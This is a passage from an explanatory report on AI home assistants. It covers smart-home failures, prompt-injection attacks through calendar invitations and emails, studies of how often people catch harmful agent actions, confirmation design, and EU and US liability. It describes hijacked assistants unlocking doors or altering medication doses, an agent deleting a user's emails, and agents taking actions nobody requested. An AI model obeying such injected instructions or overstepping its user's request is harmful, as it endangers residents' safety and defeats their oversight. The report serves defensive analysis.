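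Nicolas Papernot, a computer engineering professor at the University of Toronto, finds the warning credible. In June, Papernot's team published research on malicious software that uses an AI model to adapt its attack to each device it finds. Older worms (programs that spread by themselves) typically relied on one flaw and could infect only devices that had it. In *Hackers’ new weapon could soon hide in your smart home* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), Papernot says Anthropic's new contribution was showing that several cheap devices can run a model together. A worm would then not need a single powerful computer.

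Such a worm could attack devices directly from inside the home network, without having to fool the family's assistant. Until June 2026, for example, Home Assistant had a flaw in its integration with Konnected alarm panels. Anyone on the same network could read the state of the panel's switches and the layout of its zones without a password, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-54317* (2026). Such a flaw seems minor when only family and guests use the Wi-Fi, but it is more serious if the cheap TV box in the living room might be running malware.

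### Which failures an agent would worsen

An agent makes some of these failures worse because it chooses devices and actions by itself. Home Assistant's October release notes, *2026.10* (Nijhof, 2026), list a feature called "Connect your AI in one click", so more homes may soon have an agent connected to all their devices.

During the Aladdin Connect fault, users could tell something was wrong because their device lists were full of unfamiliar doors. An agent might not have questioned the list. If the owner had said "open the garage" while their own door was unavailable, the agent could have picked a stranger's. If asked to "close all the garage doors," it could have sent commands for hundreds of them. Genie's server would still have determined whether any door moved.

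**Effect of an agent on past failures (reasoned estimates)**

| Failure | Who could do what | How long | Known harm | With an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aladdin Connect, 2026 | Users could see strangers' doors, and possibly open them | About 18 hours | Loss of privacy, own door missing from Home Assistant | Worse: may choose a stranger's door |
| Eight Sleep beds, 2025 | Nobody could control the bed through the app | Up to a day | Heat, lost sleep | Mostly unchanged: the agent can't reach the bed either |
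| Nuki locks, 2022 | Guests or attackers on the Wi-Fi could open the door | Until the owner installed the June 2022 patches | Laboratory finding | Unchanged: the attack goes directly to the lock |
| Nexx garage doors, 2023 | Anyone online could open doors and disable alarms | At least January to April | Researcher opened only his own door | Unchanged, for the same reason |
| Ring accounts, 2019–2020 | Intruders could watch, speak and change settings | Over a month in some cases | Threats and harassment | Worse if the same password also opens the assistant |
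| Abusive partner | Someone with access could watch and control the home | Potentially for years | Fear, loss of control, stalking | Worse: complicated control becomes easier |
| OpenClaw emails, 2026 | The agent could delete emails | Until the owner reached the computer | Lost emails | The agent caused it |

[Note for the editor: the supplied pages did not cover the Ring, domestic abuse and OpenClaw passages. I wrote those from memory, so check their details before publication.]

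An agent could make domestic abuse easier even when it works as intended. An abuser who wants the heating to turn off whenever a former partner comes home currently has to build that automation in an app. With an agent, one spoken sentence might be enough. The agent could also summarise weeks of door and camera activity in seconds.

Cloud outages would mostly stay the same, although the assistant may fail along with the devices. The October 2025 AWS outage also affected Alexa+, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025). In such an outage, a family that controls everything by voice would lose the assistant and couldn't ask it what was wrong.

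### Why these incidents don't give a rate

Of the incidents above, only the two OpenClaw cases involved an agent that chose a wrong action. That doesn't mean agents cause a small share of failures in general, because the incidents are not a random sample and far more homes have had connected devices than agents.

The share also depends on what counts as an AI incident. The AI Incident Database includes the overheated beds as *Incident 1243* because Eight Sleep uses an AI model to regulate their temperature. The entry's automatic classification lists AI as the main cause, although the failure began in Amazon's address software. A count of entries about AI in the home would include this case, even though it is not evidence of whether the model made good decisions.

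Many failures are never recorded in a database. The Aladdin Connect leak became public quickly because Home Assistant's users tend to be technically skilled and post detailed reports. Someone who only asks an assistant "is the garage closed?" might have heard a plausible answer and noticed nothing. Better logs would help, and Frenck (2026) announced in *2026.9* that Home Assistant's activity list now shows why something changed.

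Even a complete list of incidents would not give a rate without the number of users. A thousand wrongly cancelled appointments would be alarming among 10,000 users but much less so among 100 million. Pingoru's *Brivo Smart Home gateways experiencing issues* (2026) lists six incidents between June and October at Brivo, which sells access systems for buildings. It doesn't give the number of homes affected by each one, so it can't show how likely a resident was to have a problem.

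The lack of known malicious attacks through assistants is hard to interpret for the same reason. If researchers closely monitored 1,000 randomly chosen homes for a year and found no attack, the true yearly rate would probably be below about 0.3%. Nobody has published such a study. Google could provide a useful figure more easily by publishing how many calendar changes users undo out of every million that Gemini makes. Some people would undo a change because they had changed their mind, but a sudden rise in undone changes after an update would still be a warning.

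## Do people notice and stop a wrong action?

Siri and Gemini ask the user to confirm some risky actions, but a confirmation prompt only stops a wrong action if the user reads it, understands it and says no.

Research on older phones suggests that many people won't notice and stop a wrong action. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 others. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions on one screen before installation, and users had to accept them all or not install the app. About 17% of each group looked at the list. Only 8 of 302 people correctly answered three questions about what permissions allow. Fewer than half of those asked about permission to read calendar events knew that it allowed only reading.

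Ten of the observed users knew about the permission list but didn't look at it, though three of them said they had in the past. One person had stopped worrying about location access because so many apps requested it. Android now asks about sensitive permissions when an app needs them, so the 17% figure is out of date. But people still tend to respond less to a signal the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Agents could make this worse because they may ask for permission many times a day.

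### Approving by habit

The best recent data on habituation come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. When Claude presented a plan for a whole task, however, users rejected 39% of the plans. A plan is probably easier to judge than a single command, and users see it before the work starts.

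Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Testers who click without reading also reach their fiftieth request sooner, which may explain part of the decline. Anthropic had a reason to publish these results because it was replacing most requests with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

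Users understandably get used to approving requests without reading them. If one request in 1,000 is wrong, a user who does this makes the right choice 999 times and may never find out about the one mistake.

### Experiments with planted mistakes

People can approve actions they didn't request even when those actions are everyday ones, which should be easier to judge than programming commands. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as correcting a calendar event and booking a ride to the airport. Seven went beyond what the user had requested. When the assistant asked about every action, people approved 40% of those seven.

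Some unrequested actions are welcome. For example, 88% of this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. But 35% also let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and the same share let it read private messages.

Two other experiments used problems that were harder to see. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked on tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people programmed with an agent that sometimes made errors the supplied checks couldn't detect.

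**How often people caught a planted problem**

| Study | People | Problem | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | Dangerous command in a request for approval | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 people, asked about every action | Action the user hadn't requested | 60% |
| Li and colleagues | 303 people, three tasks each | Agent compromised by an attacker | 8.6% with a notice at the start, 20% with constant reminders, 25% with alerts that interrupted the task |
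| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Hidden error in the agent's code | 39% (28 of 71) |

Yan's participants did best, probably because each request described the action in plain words. In Li and colleagues' study, people had to notice for themselves that the agent's work looked odd, and the researchers asked about it only afterwards. Participants rated a medical report as the most serious task, yet only 7.3% noticed anything wrong with it.

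The interrupting alerts worked best, but only 25% of people who got them noticed the problem, compared with 20% of those who got reminders. That advantage is uncertain because the paper gives two different sets of group sizes, and by one of them the difference is 15 people out of 60 versus 12 out of 60.

People who miss a mistake often feel sure that there isn't one. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study failed to fix the hidden error in 43 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An obvious failure made them more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors in the task right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task without errors came in between. A wrong calendar entry is much like a hidden error because it looks fine until the day of the appointment.

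Supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people completed some web tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator doing others. The websites contained manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box to share the user's data. When people worked alone, 33% avoided the ticked box, compared with 80% when they supervised the agent. Part of the improvement came from Operator stopping at that point to ask. Supervisors also focused on the path the agent had chosen and paid less attention to everything else.

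### What people say they want to approve

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 US adults how much of various tasks they would hand over to an AI, from none (0) to all (4). The average was 2.4 for travel, 2.1 for household tasks, just under 2 for physical health and 1.5 for mental health. Only 10% of answers about physical health were for full automation. In 77% of the comments about scheduling appointments, participants wanted the AI to do the work itself, but one participant wanted it to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The participants were mostly keen on AI, so the general public might want to hand over less.

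People who want to approve an assistant's actions may not examine them. A second group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they could let the assistant act automatically, have it ask first, or forbid the action. They chose "ask me first" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked about actions they hadn't requested, they approved 67% of them. They approved 24 of 56 actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

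The group that set rules blocked only 40% of unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that set none. Some people may have changed their minds for good reasons. But "ask me first" postpones the decision to a moment when approving is the quickest way to continue, so it is a less cautious choice than it seems. Participants in both groups reported feeling in control, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence that a confirmation works.

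### What a confirmation should show

Some requests for approval don't give users enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents that work on computer files. In 31 of them, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

An informative confirmation states the action, its target, the values and where the request came from. The cleaner's visit and the medication list, discussed in earlier sections, show how this differs from an uninformative confirmation.

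**Vague and specific confirmations for the same action**

| Action | Vague | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a door | "Unlock the door for the cleaner?" | "Unlock the front door at 3:00 a.m. tomorrow? The time comes from an invitation. The sender isn't in your contacts." |
| Editing a medication list | "Update your medications?" | "Remove apixaban, 5 mg twice a day? You said: 'I've stopped taking the omeprazole.'" |

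Most people would approve the vague version of the first request because they are expecting the cleaner. In the second example, the model has mixed up two drugs without detecting the error, but showing the user's own words next to the planned change lets the user spot it.

Ordinary code should fill in these details from the tool call. If the model writes the question itself, an attacker who has hijacked the model can also control the question, as in the second attack on Gemini.

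There is little direct evidence that specific confirmations lead to better decisions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, recommends showing what an action will change, but lists the benefit as a hypothesis for future research. Yan's requests already named the amount, recipient or data involved, and people still approved 40% of the unrequested actions. Those requests didn't include a reminder of what people had originally asked for, which might have helped. Extra detail takes longer to read, so designers should probably save the longest confirmations for unusual cases.

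### Confirming by voice

Users can't reread a spoken confirmation to check the time or compare two drug names, and someone who is cooking or driving may catch only the last few words. The assistant could say the unusual detail first and ask the user to repeat it, for example by answering "three a.m." instead of "yes". This would make it harder to approve an action by reflex, but it would be tiresome for everyday requests.

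*Morae* (2025) describes an agent for people who use screen readers, which read a screen's contents aloud. The agent pauses when the user has a choice to make and announces each completed step. Participants rated how aware they felt of the results at an average of 6.4, compared with 4.6 for Operator. One said that it made clear when a change in Google Calendar had gone through. These ratings are encouraging, but people who feel informed may still miss a mistake.

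*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tested 28 voice-agent systems with identical words spoken in different ways. When the sound of the voice called for a more protective action, all 28 tended to follow the words instead. A home assistant with the same weakness could treat a frightened or doubtful "yes" as ordinary permission.

### When the user is asleep

If an agent asks permission to unlock a door at three in the morning, everyone may be asleep, so silence should count as a refusal. The same rule could cause harm if the house is freezing and the agent asks whether to turn the heating back on, because the heating would stay off until someone woke up. A thermostat with a minimum temperature set would turn the heating on without waking anyone.

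Users can also approve a kind of action in advance, but the assistant has to be sure that they did. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) gives an example in which an assistant offers to accept one invitation, then says it will accept any future invitation when the user is free. The user ignores this and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months later, another invitation arrives. In the researchers' test, the assistant should ask about it, because the user never agreed to the rule.

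### Shared homes and carers

In a shared home, the person who approves an action may not be the one it affects. One flatmate could approve turning down the heating to save money while another is at home with a baby. Wheeler and colleagues asked participants how much each task affected people they cared about. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as trust in the AI, the answers didn't predict how much of the task participants wanted to automate. That result is an average over 45 very different tasks, and people may be more careful about heating. Still, designers shouldn't assume that the person approving an action is thinking of everyone else in the home.

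An assistant could notify everyone in the home about important changes, or require a second person's approval before it turns off an alarm. Either could help a family whose members trust each other, but notifications would also help an abusive partner monitor the household.

A carer may have to answer a question without knowing the facts. Suppose an assistant asks a woman who is at work whether to log her father's evening insulin, and she can't see whether he has injected it. He may skip a dose he needs if she wrongly says yes, or inject twice if she wrongly says no. If he is able to answer, the assistant should ask him directly. It should also name the person whose record it is about to change, since the carer may use the same app for her own medication.

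The detection experiments above didn't test shared homes or carers, so nobody knows how much such measures would help.

### Asking less often

The main argument for fewer approval requests is that people pay more attention to rare ones. Too many requests can also lead users to turn them off. In 80 of the 290 reports about file problems, users had let the agent act without asking. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed its requests or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) consider permanent approval the worst of the common remedies for frequent requests in terms of long-term security, because every click adds to what the agent may do without asking.

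*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found that the main alternative in commercial agents is often a second AI model that reviews each action and gives the user little or no control.

The argument for always asking is that software, which also makes mistakes, doesn't have to decide which actions are dangerous. Yan built a classifier to sort an agent's functions by their consequences, and it failed to stop 14% of the functions in a forbidden category.

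A third group in Yan's study was asked to approve fewer actions. An AI model allowed eight harmless actions and asked the user to approve the other ten, including all seven that the user hadn't requested. People approved 46% of those seven, slightly more than the 40% in the group that had to approve all 18 actions. Asking less often didn't make people stricter, although 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone.

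For a home assistant, it still seems better to ask for approval based on an action's risk, as long as ordinary code always requires approval for a short list of serious actions, such as unlocking a door or removing a medication. Most households rarely ask an assistant to do either, so these approval requests should be rare enough to get attention. In May 2026, Wang, Li and Tian found no product that adjusted its approval requests to the risk. Siri's risk evaluation now appears to do this, and Apple could show how well it works by publishing how often users decline.

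An assistant could also learn when to ask. Yan suggests that after a user has repeatedly approved messages to the same person, the assistant could offer to stop asking before it messages that person. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. The assistant should therefore make the offer when the user isn't in the middle of another task.

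### Undo and delay

For many actions, an assistant can make the change immediately, tell the user and offer to undo it. The user then judges the actual result instead of a prediction. This works well for lights and new calendar entries, which people tend to notice, but badly for an unlocked door or a medication list that the user rarely opens.

A delay gives the user time to object before the assistant acts. Yan proposes a short countdown for reversible actions but has not tested it. Delays could be even more valuable for actions that are hard to reverse, such as giving up a hospital appointment. The assistant could hold the cancellation until the evening and mark the appointment as "to be cancelled" in the calendar, although the clinic would then have less time to offer the slot to someone else. A ten-second countdown would be useless to someone who is driving or asleep, so the length of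 the delay should depend on when the user is next likely to look.

If an assistant counts down and then acts unless the user cancels, it treats no response as consent. This is acceptable for moving a lunch but not for unlocking a door.

An assistant can wait to replace an entry in a medication list until the user has checked the change. If a user seems to have stopped taking apixaban, the assistant could mark the drug as "possibly stopped" and continue to warn against ibuprofen in the meantime.

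## Who is legally responsible for the harm

Suppose a burglar sends Maria a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions. When she asks her assistant about the next day's events, it follows the instructions and schedules her front door to unlock at 3 a.m. The burglar takes a necklace and breaks a glass cabinet. When Maria comes downstairs, the burglar knocks her over and she breaks her wrist.

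In a second hypothetical case, Tom takes 25 mg of chlorthalidone a day for high blood pressure. He has connected a chatbot to his email, and hidden text in a message makes the chatbot change the dose in his medication list to 50 mg. A week later, Tom asks the chatbot how much to take. He follows the answer and is hospitalized with dangerously low potassium.

Both attackers have probably committed crimes and owe their victims compensation. But Maria and Tom may never find them, and a burglar may have no money, so the victims will seek compensation from the companies involved. A negligence claim depends on whether a company owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care. A product liability claim depends on whether the product was defective, and can succeed even if its maker was careful. In both kinds of claim, the victim has to show that the lack of care or the defect caused the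 harm.

### When an assistant is defective in Europe

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a phone or on a company's servers. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The date in the original text was 9 December, but the EU has since corrected it, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of the member states by the law firm Reed Smith.

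A lock that Maria bought in 2024 stays under the old rules. However, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a substantial modification can bring an older product under the new rules. An update that lets an AI agent open the lock might count as a substantial modification if it creates a new risk that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the effect of other connected products and any cybersecurity requirements. If a product is meant to prevent damage, such as a front-door lock, courts must also consider any failure to do so.

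A successful attack does not prove that the assistant is defective. Its maker could argue that no language model fully resists prompt injection, so nobody can expect a perfect assistant. Maria could reply that people can still expect a company that knows this to require a PIN before the model opens a door. Google already keeps Gemini from unlocking doors. A safer rival does not by itself make a product defective, but it helps show that a safer design was possible.

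The maker could also use the development risk defence, which applies if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This should fail, because security researchers have written about prompt injection since 2022. The defence does not cover a known defect just because it has no complete fix.

A company's liability for a defective product does not shrink when a third party, such as a burglar, also contributes to the damage. The European Parliament and Council give the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The company also cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale, if the defect came from software or missing security updates within the manufacturer's control.

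### The lock maker and the phone maker

Maria may also have a claim against the company that made the lock. The directive treats a voice-assistant service that controls a product as a component of that product if the service is within the manufacturer's control. This condition is met if the manufacturer presents the assistant as part of the lock, but not if it only makes the connection technically possible or recommends a brand. The lock maker's liability may therefore depend on how its packaging describes the assistant.

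If the assistant is a component, Maria can claim full compensation from either company and leave them to divide the cost between them. Otherwise, she has to show that the lock itself was defective, perhaps because it accepted unlocking commands without a PIN.

On an iPhone, the operating system's maker is easy to identify because Apple makes both the system and Siri. On an Android phone, the manufacturer may be liable alongside the developer for an assistant it preinstalled. If Maria installed the assistant herself, she would probably need to show that a check in the operating system failed.

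The directive does not cover free, open-source software supplied outside a business. People who build their own insulin app from such software may therefore have no manufacturer to sue under it.

### A stolen necklace and a wrong number

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of private data. Maria could claim for her wrist, the cabinet and any lasting trauma that a doctor diagnoses. According to The Insurer's *Product liability 2.0* (2024), the directive removes the old €500 threshold for property damage, so she could claim for the cabinet even if it was worth less than that.

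It is harder to say whether the directive covers the stolen necklace, because it compensates for "damage to, or destruction of" property and does not mention theft, and the burglar presumably did not damage the necklace. A court might interpret "damage" broadly, but Maria would be safer relying on national contract or negligence law, which the directive leaves in place.

Tom could claim for his injury and lost income. He could also claim for the altered dose as corrupted data, but that part of the claim is worth little because his clinic can give him the correct dose for free.

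The chatbot's maker has a better defence against Tom than against Maria, because information is not a product under the directive. In a 2021 case, a reader of the Austrian newspaper *Krone* had a skin reaction after following its printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when it should have said minutes. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The chatbot's maker could argue that Tom's dose was likewise wrong information, not a defective product.

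Tom would reply that his complaint is about software that let a stranger change his medication list by sending an email. That seems the better argument, but it would be weaker if nobody had tampered with the list and the model had given the wrong dose.

Tom's clinic is probably not liable, because it prescribed the right dose and never saw the chatbot's list. That would change if a doctor had carelessly copied 50 mg from Tom's phone into the clinic's record. If the hostile message had gone to the clinic and the clinic's agent had changed the record, Tom could also argue that the clinic chose or supervised the software badly.

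Time limits could defeat a claim over a deleted allergy record. A victim has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, but the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market. The ten-year limit rises to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. This extension probably would not cover an allergic reaction, which appears within minutes of exposure, even if the record was deleted 11 years earlier.

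### Proving what the assistant did

Maria's lock history may show that a command from her account opened the door at 3 a.m., but not what caused the command. The text the model received and the tool call it produced would show the cause, but the assistant's maker may be the only one with those records.

The directive deals with this imbalance in stages:

1. Maria presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the invitation and the lock history.
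2. The court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. The company may have to compile the evidence in a form that others can understand.
3. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
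4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, Maria only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She does not have to explain how the model works.
5. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive gives an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. A door that unlocks for a burglar seems comparable, but the lock maker would answer that its lock correctly carried out a valid command. A claim of obvious malfunction is stronger against the assistant's maker.

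A company cannot hand over logs it never kept. Apple, for example, might not be able to find Maria's request if it still keeps Siri requests separate from users' accounts. The directive presumes a defect if a product lacks logging that another law requires. If no other law requires it, Maria would have to rely on the fourth stage.

The company can request evidence too, including Maria's calendar and messages, so she should keep the invitation and leave her home's activity history on.

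Even a complete log can mislead a court. In the second attack on Gemini described earlier, the user said "yes" to one question and the software treated the answer as permission for something else. A log entry that reads "user confirmed" is fair evidence of consent only if the log also records the question as the user saw or heard it.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

An EU directive generally does not let one private party sue another until national law puts it into effect. In late summer 2026, the law firm Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished doing this. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

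Germany has since caught up. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* by the Austrian blogger Januschewsky (2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. If Maria lived in Vienna, a court would have to interpret the old Austrian law in line with the directive as far as possible, but couldn't ignore what the old law says. She might also have a claim against the Austrian state for the delay.

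The national laws should be nearly identical, because the directive forbids both stricter and weaker rules except where it allows a choice. But Finland does not let companies use the development risk defence, and both Finland and Sweden have drafted wording that may make it easier for claimants to show excessive difficulty. Reed Smith doubts that the directive permits this wording, so courts may have to decide.

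### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for makers of connected products and software. It does not provide compensation for victims, but breaking one of its safety requirements could lead a court to presume a defect in Maria's case.

Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) sets out the deadlines. A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include a flaw that allows prompt injection, but a researcher's demonstration would not trigger the reporting duty unless someone had also exploited the flaw maliciously.

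*EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Stanislavova, 2026) explains that, from December 2027, digital products must meet the Act's security requirements to be sold in the EU. The Act lists general-purpose home assistants, smart locks and alarm systems among the products that face stricter assessment. Where relevant to the risk, products must record internal activity, such as changes to data and the use of functions, although users can opt out. This could supply the logging duty that the liability directive lacks. Until December 2027, there may be no requirement to record why Maria's door opened.

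### Negligence and product claims in the United States

The United States has no equivalent national law, so Maria's case would depend mainly on her state's law. In California, people and companies must pay for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. Unlike the European directive, a negligence claim there could also cover the necklace.

The assistant's maker would argue that the burglar caused the loss. American courts are often reluctant to make a company pay for a stranger's crime, but they are more willing when the risk of that crime is what made the company's conduct careless. That exception may apply here, because the main reason to secure a door is to keep out burglars. Since 2025, published attacks on Gemini have also made it hard for a maker to call such an attack unforeseeable.

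Product liability is less certain, because courts developed it for physical goods and disagree about whether it applies to software. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed in a case about a teenager's suicide, but only to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in the chatbot's replies. Tom could use the same distinction, although the ruling did not decide whether Character.AI was liable.

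California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, also bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, found no example of a defendant who had succeeded with this argument. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would exclude evidence about causation or other people's fault. The final text, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, expressly allows such evidence. The assistant's maker can therefore blame the burglar, argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, or show that Maria had disabled a PIN.

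The ban applies to users as well. If the burglar also took a laptop belonging to Maria's flatmate, and the flatmate sued, Maria couldn't defend herself by saying the assistant had acted on its own. The flatmate would still have to show that Maria had been careless.

**Likely legal position of each party (reasoned estimates)**

| Party | Maria's burglary | Tom's wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Liable, but hard to find | Liable, but hard to find |
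| Assistant maker | Most exposed, especially if no PIN was required | Exposed, but may argue that a wrong dose is only information |
| Operating-system maker | Exposed if it also made the assistant or its own check failed | The same |
| Lock maker | Exposed if the lock had no PIN option or the assistant was part of the product | Not involved |
| Clinic | Not involved | Probably not liable unless it copied the error or its own agent made it |
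| User | May receive less if she had disabled a safeguard | May receive less if he ignored the label on the bottle |

### Health rules that miss Tom's case

The main American health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to health insurers, most clinics and the contractors that handle data for them. It requires them to protect electronic records against improper changes as well as theft. A clinic whose AI agent altered a record because of malicious instructions in a letter might therefore have broken the law. But HIPAA generally does not cover a chatbot that a patient chooses, even if the chatbot holds a copy of the clinic's medication list. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, although they may be able to use a violation as evidence in a negligence case.

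The Federal Trade Commission's Health Breach Notification Rule fills part of this gap. It covers many health apps outside HIPAA and requires them to notify users when someone obtains their health data without permission. The rule probably covers Tom's list if the chatbot can combine data from several sources. But an attacker can change 25 mg to 50 mg on the list without obtaining any data, so the company might not have to tell him. The commission can also act against unfair or deceptive practices, as it did against Ring, but such a case would not necessarily cover Tom's hospital bill.

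Whether the Food and Drug Administration regulates software as a medical device depends largely on the software's intended purpose. An app that calculates a patient's insulin dose is generally a device, but one that only stores a medication list generally is not. Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, if they can check the basis for its recommendations, but the exemption does not cover advice for patients.

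A general chatbot can move between these categories within one conversation. It stores Tom's list, which looks like record-keeping, and then tells him how much to take, which looks more like treatment. If its maker promotes it only for general information, the agency may never review the step that hurt him.

### When an assistant makes a contract

An injected message could also make an assistant order goods or cancel an appointment that carries a fee. Almost every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises such contracts, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

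The state rule lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's automated system, if that system gave them no chance to correct the error. This fits a person who types 10 instead of 1 on a shop's website, but it does not clearly help someone whose own assistant ordered ten because of a hidden instruction. That person would have to argue that the order was not attributable to them, and the shop would reply that it had received a normal order from their account.

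The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, offers some guidance. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that an agent should disclose whom it works for, so that the other side can decide whether to accept the deal. The paper suggests that courts might hold developers liable if they hide this. However, neither disclosure nor registration with a booking service would reveal that somebody had hijacked the assistant.

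### How far the Air Canada case reaches

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake concerned wrong information given to a customer. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because its policy required customers to request it before the flight. In the case, it argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

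In 2024, the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument and ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including fees. The tribunal found that it made no difference whether the wrong information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page.

Tom's case resembles Moffatt's because both relied on something a chatbot told them. Maria was asleep when the door opened, so she did not rely on any statement and would need a different legal theory, such as negligence or product liability. The tribunal that decided Moffatt's case handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

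The principle that a company cannot disclaim responsibility for its software extends reasonably to the software's actions. But the Air Canada ruling does not establish that an assistant's maker must pay for everything the assistant does, because Air Canada's chatbot acted for the company, whereas a personal assistant acts for its user. If Maria's assistant sent a neighbour a false message, the neighbour could cite the same principle against Maria.

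### Terms of service

Companies often try to shift risk to users in advance. Google, for example, states that Gemini's home controls are "for convenience only." OpenAI's US terms in 2025 capped its liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. They also required most disputes to be decided by a private arbitrator instead of a court.

In the EU, such terms should have little effect on Maria's claim for her wrist injury. The directive does not let a contract limit liability towards an injured person, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The terms might still affect her claim for the necklace if she has to bring it under national law.

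American law is more favourable to such terms but also limits them. For consumer goods, the commercial code that most states use presumes that a clause excluding compensation for personal injury is unfair, though it is disputed whether an online assistant counts as goods. Terms also normally bind only people who accepted them, so a flatmate who never used the assistant may have a stronger claim than its owner.

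### Whether "confirm" moves the blame

If the assistant had asked, "Unlock the door for the cleaner?" and Maria had tapped "confirm", the company would say that she caused the burglary. Under the European directive, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault, for example by not installing an update that would have prevented the damage.

But the directive also counts foreseeable lapses of concentration, such as those of a person operating machinery, as part of a product's normal use. The experiments described earlier, in which people approved harmful actions by habit, would help Maria argue that a careless tap is just as foreseeable. They also give makers good reason not to rely on users reading every request.

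In California, a jury divides the fault by percentage. If Maria's losses were $20,000 and the jury found her 30% responsible, she could receive at most $14,000. In many other states, a victim whose share of the fault passes a threshold of about half receives nothing. If Maria's share were near that threshold, having tapped "confirm" could reduce her compensation from almost half of her losses to nothing. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) examines how mock jurors respond to such "liability cliffs".

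It would be fair to shift blame to the person who tapped to approve a request only if the request was specific enough to show what was wrong. The question about the cleaner was not specific enough. By the same test, Tom would deserve more blame for approving a clearly displayed change from 25 mg to 50 mg than for trusting a list that changed without his knowledge.

### Strict liability, logs or insurance

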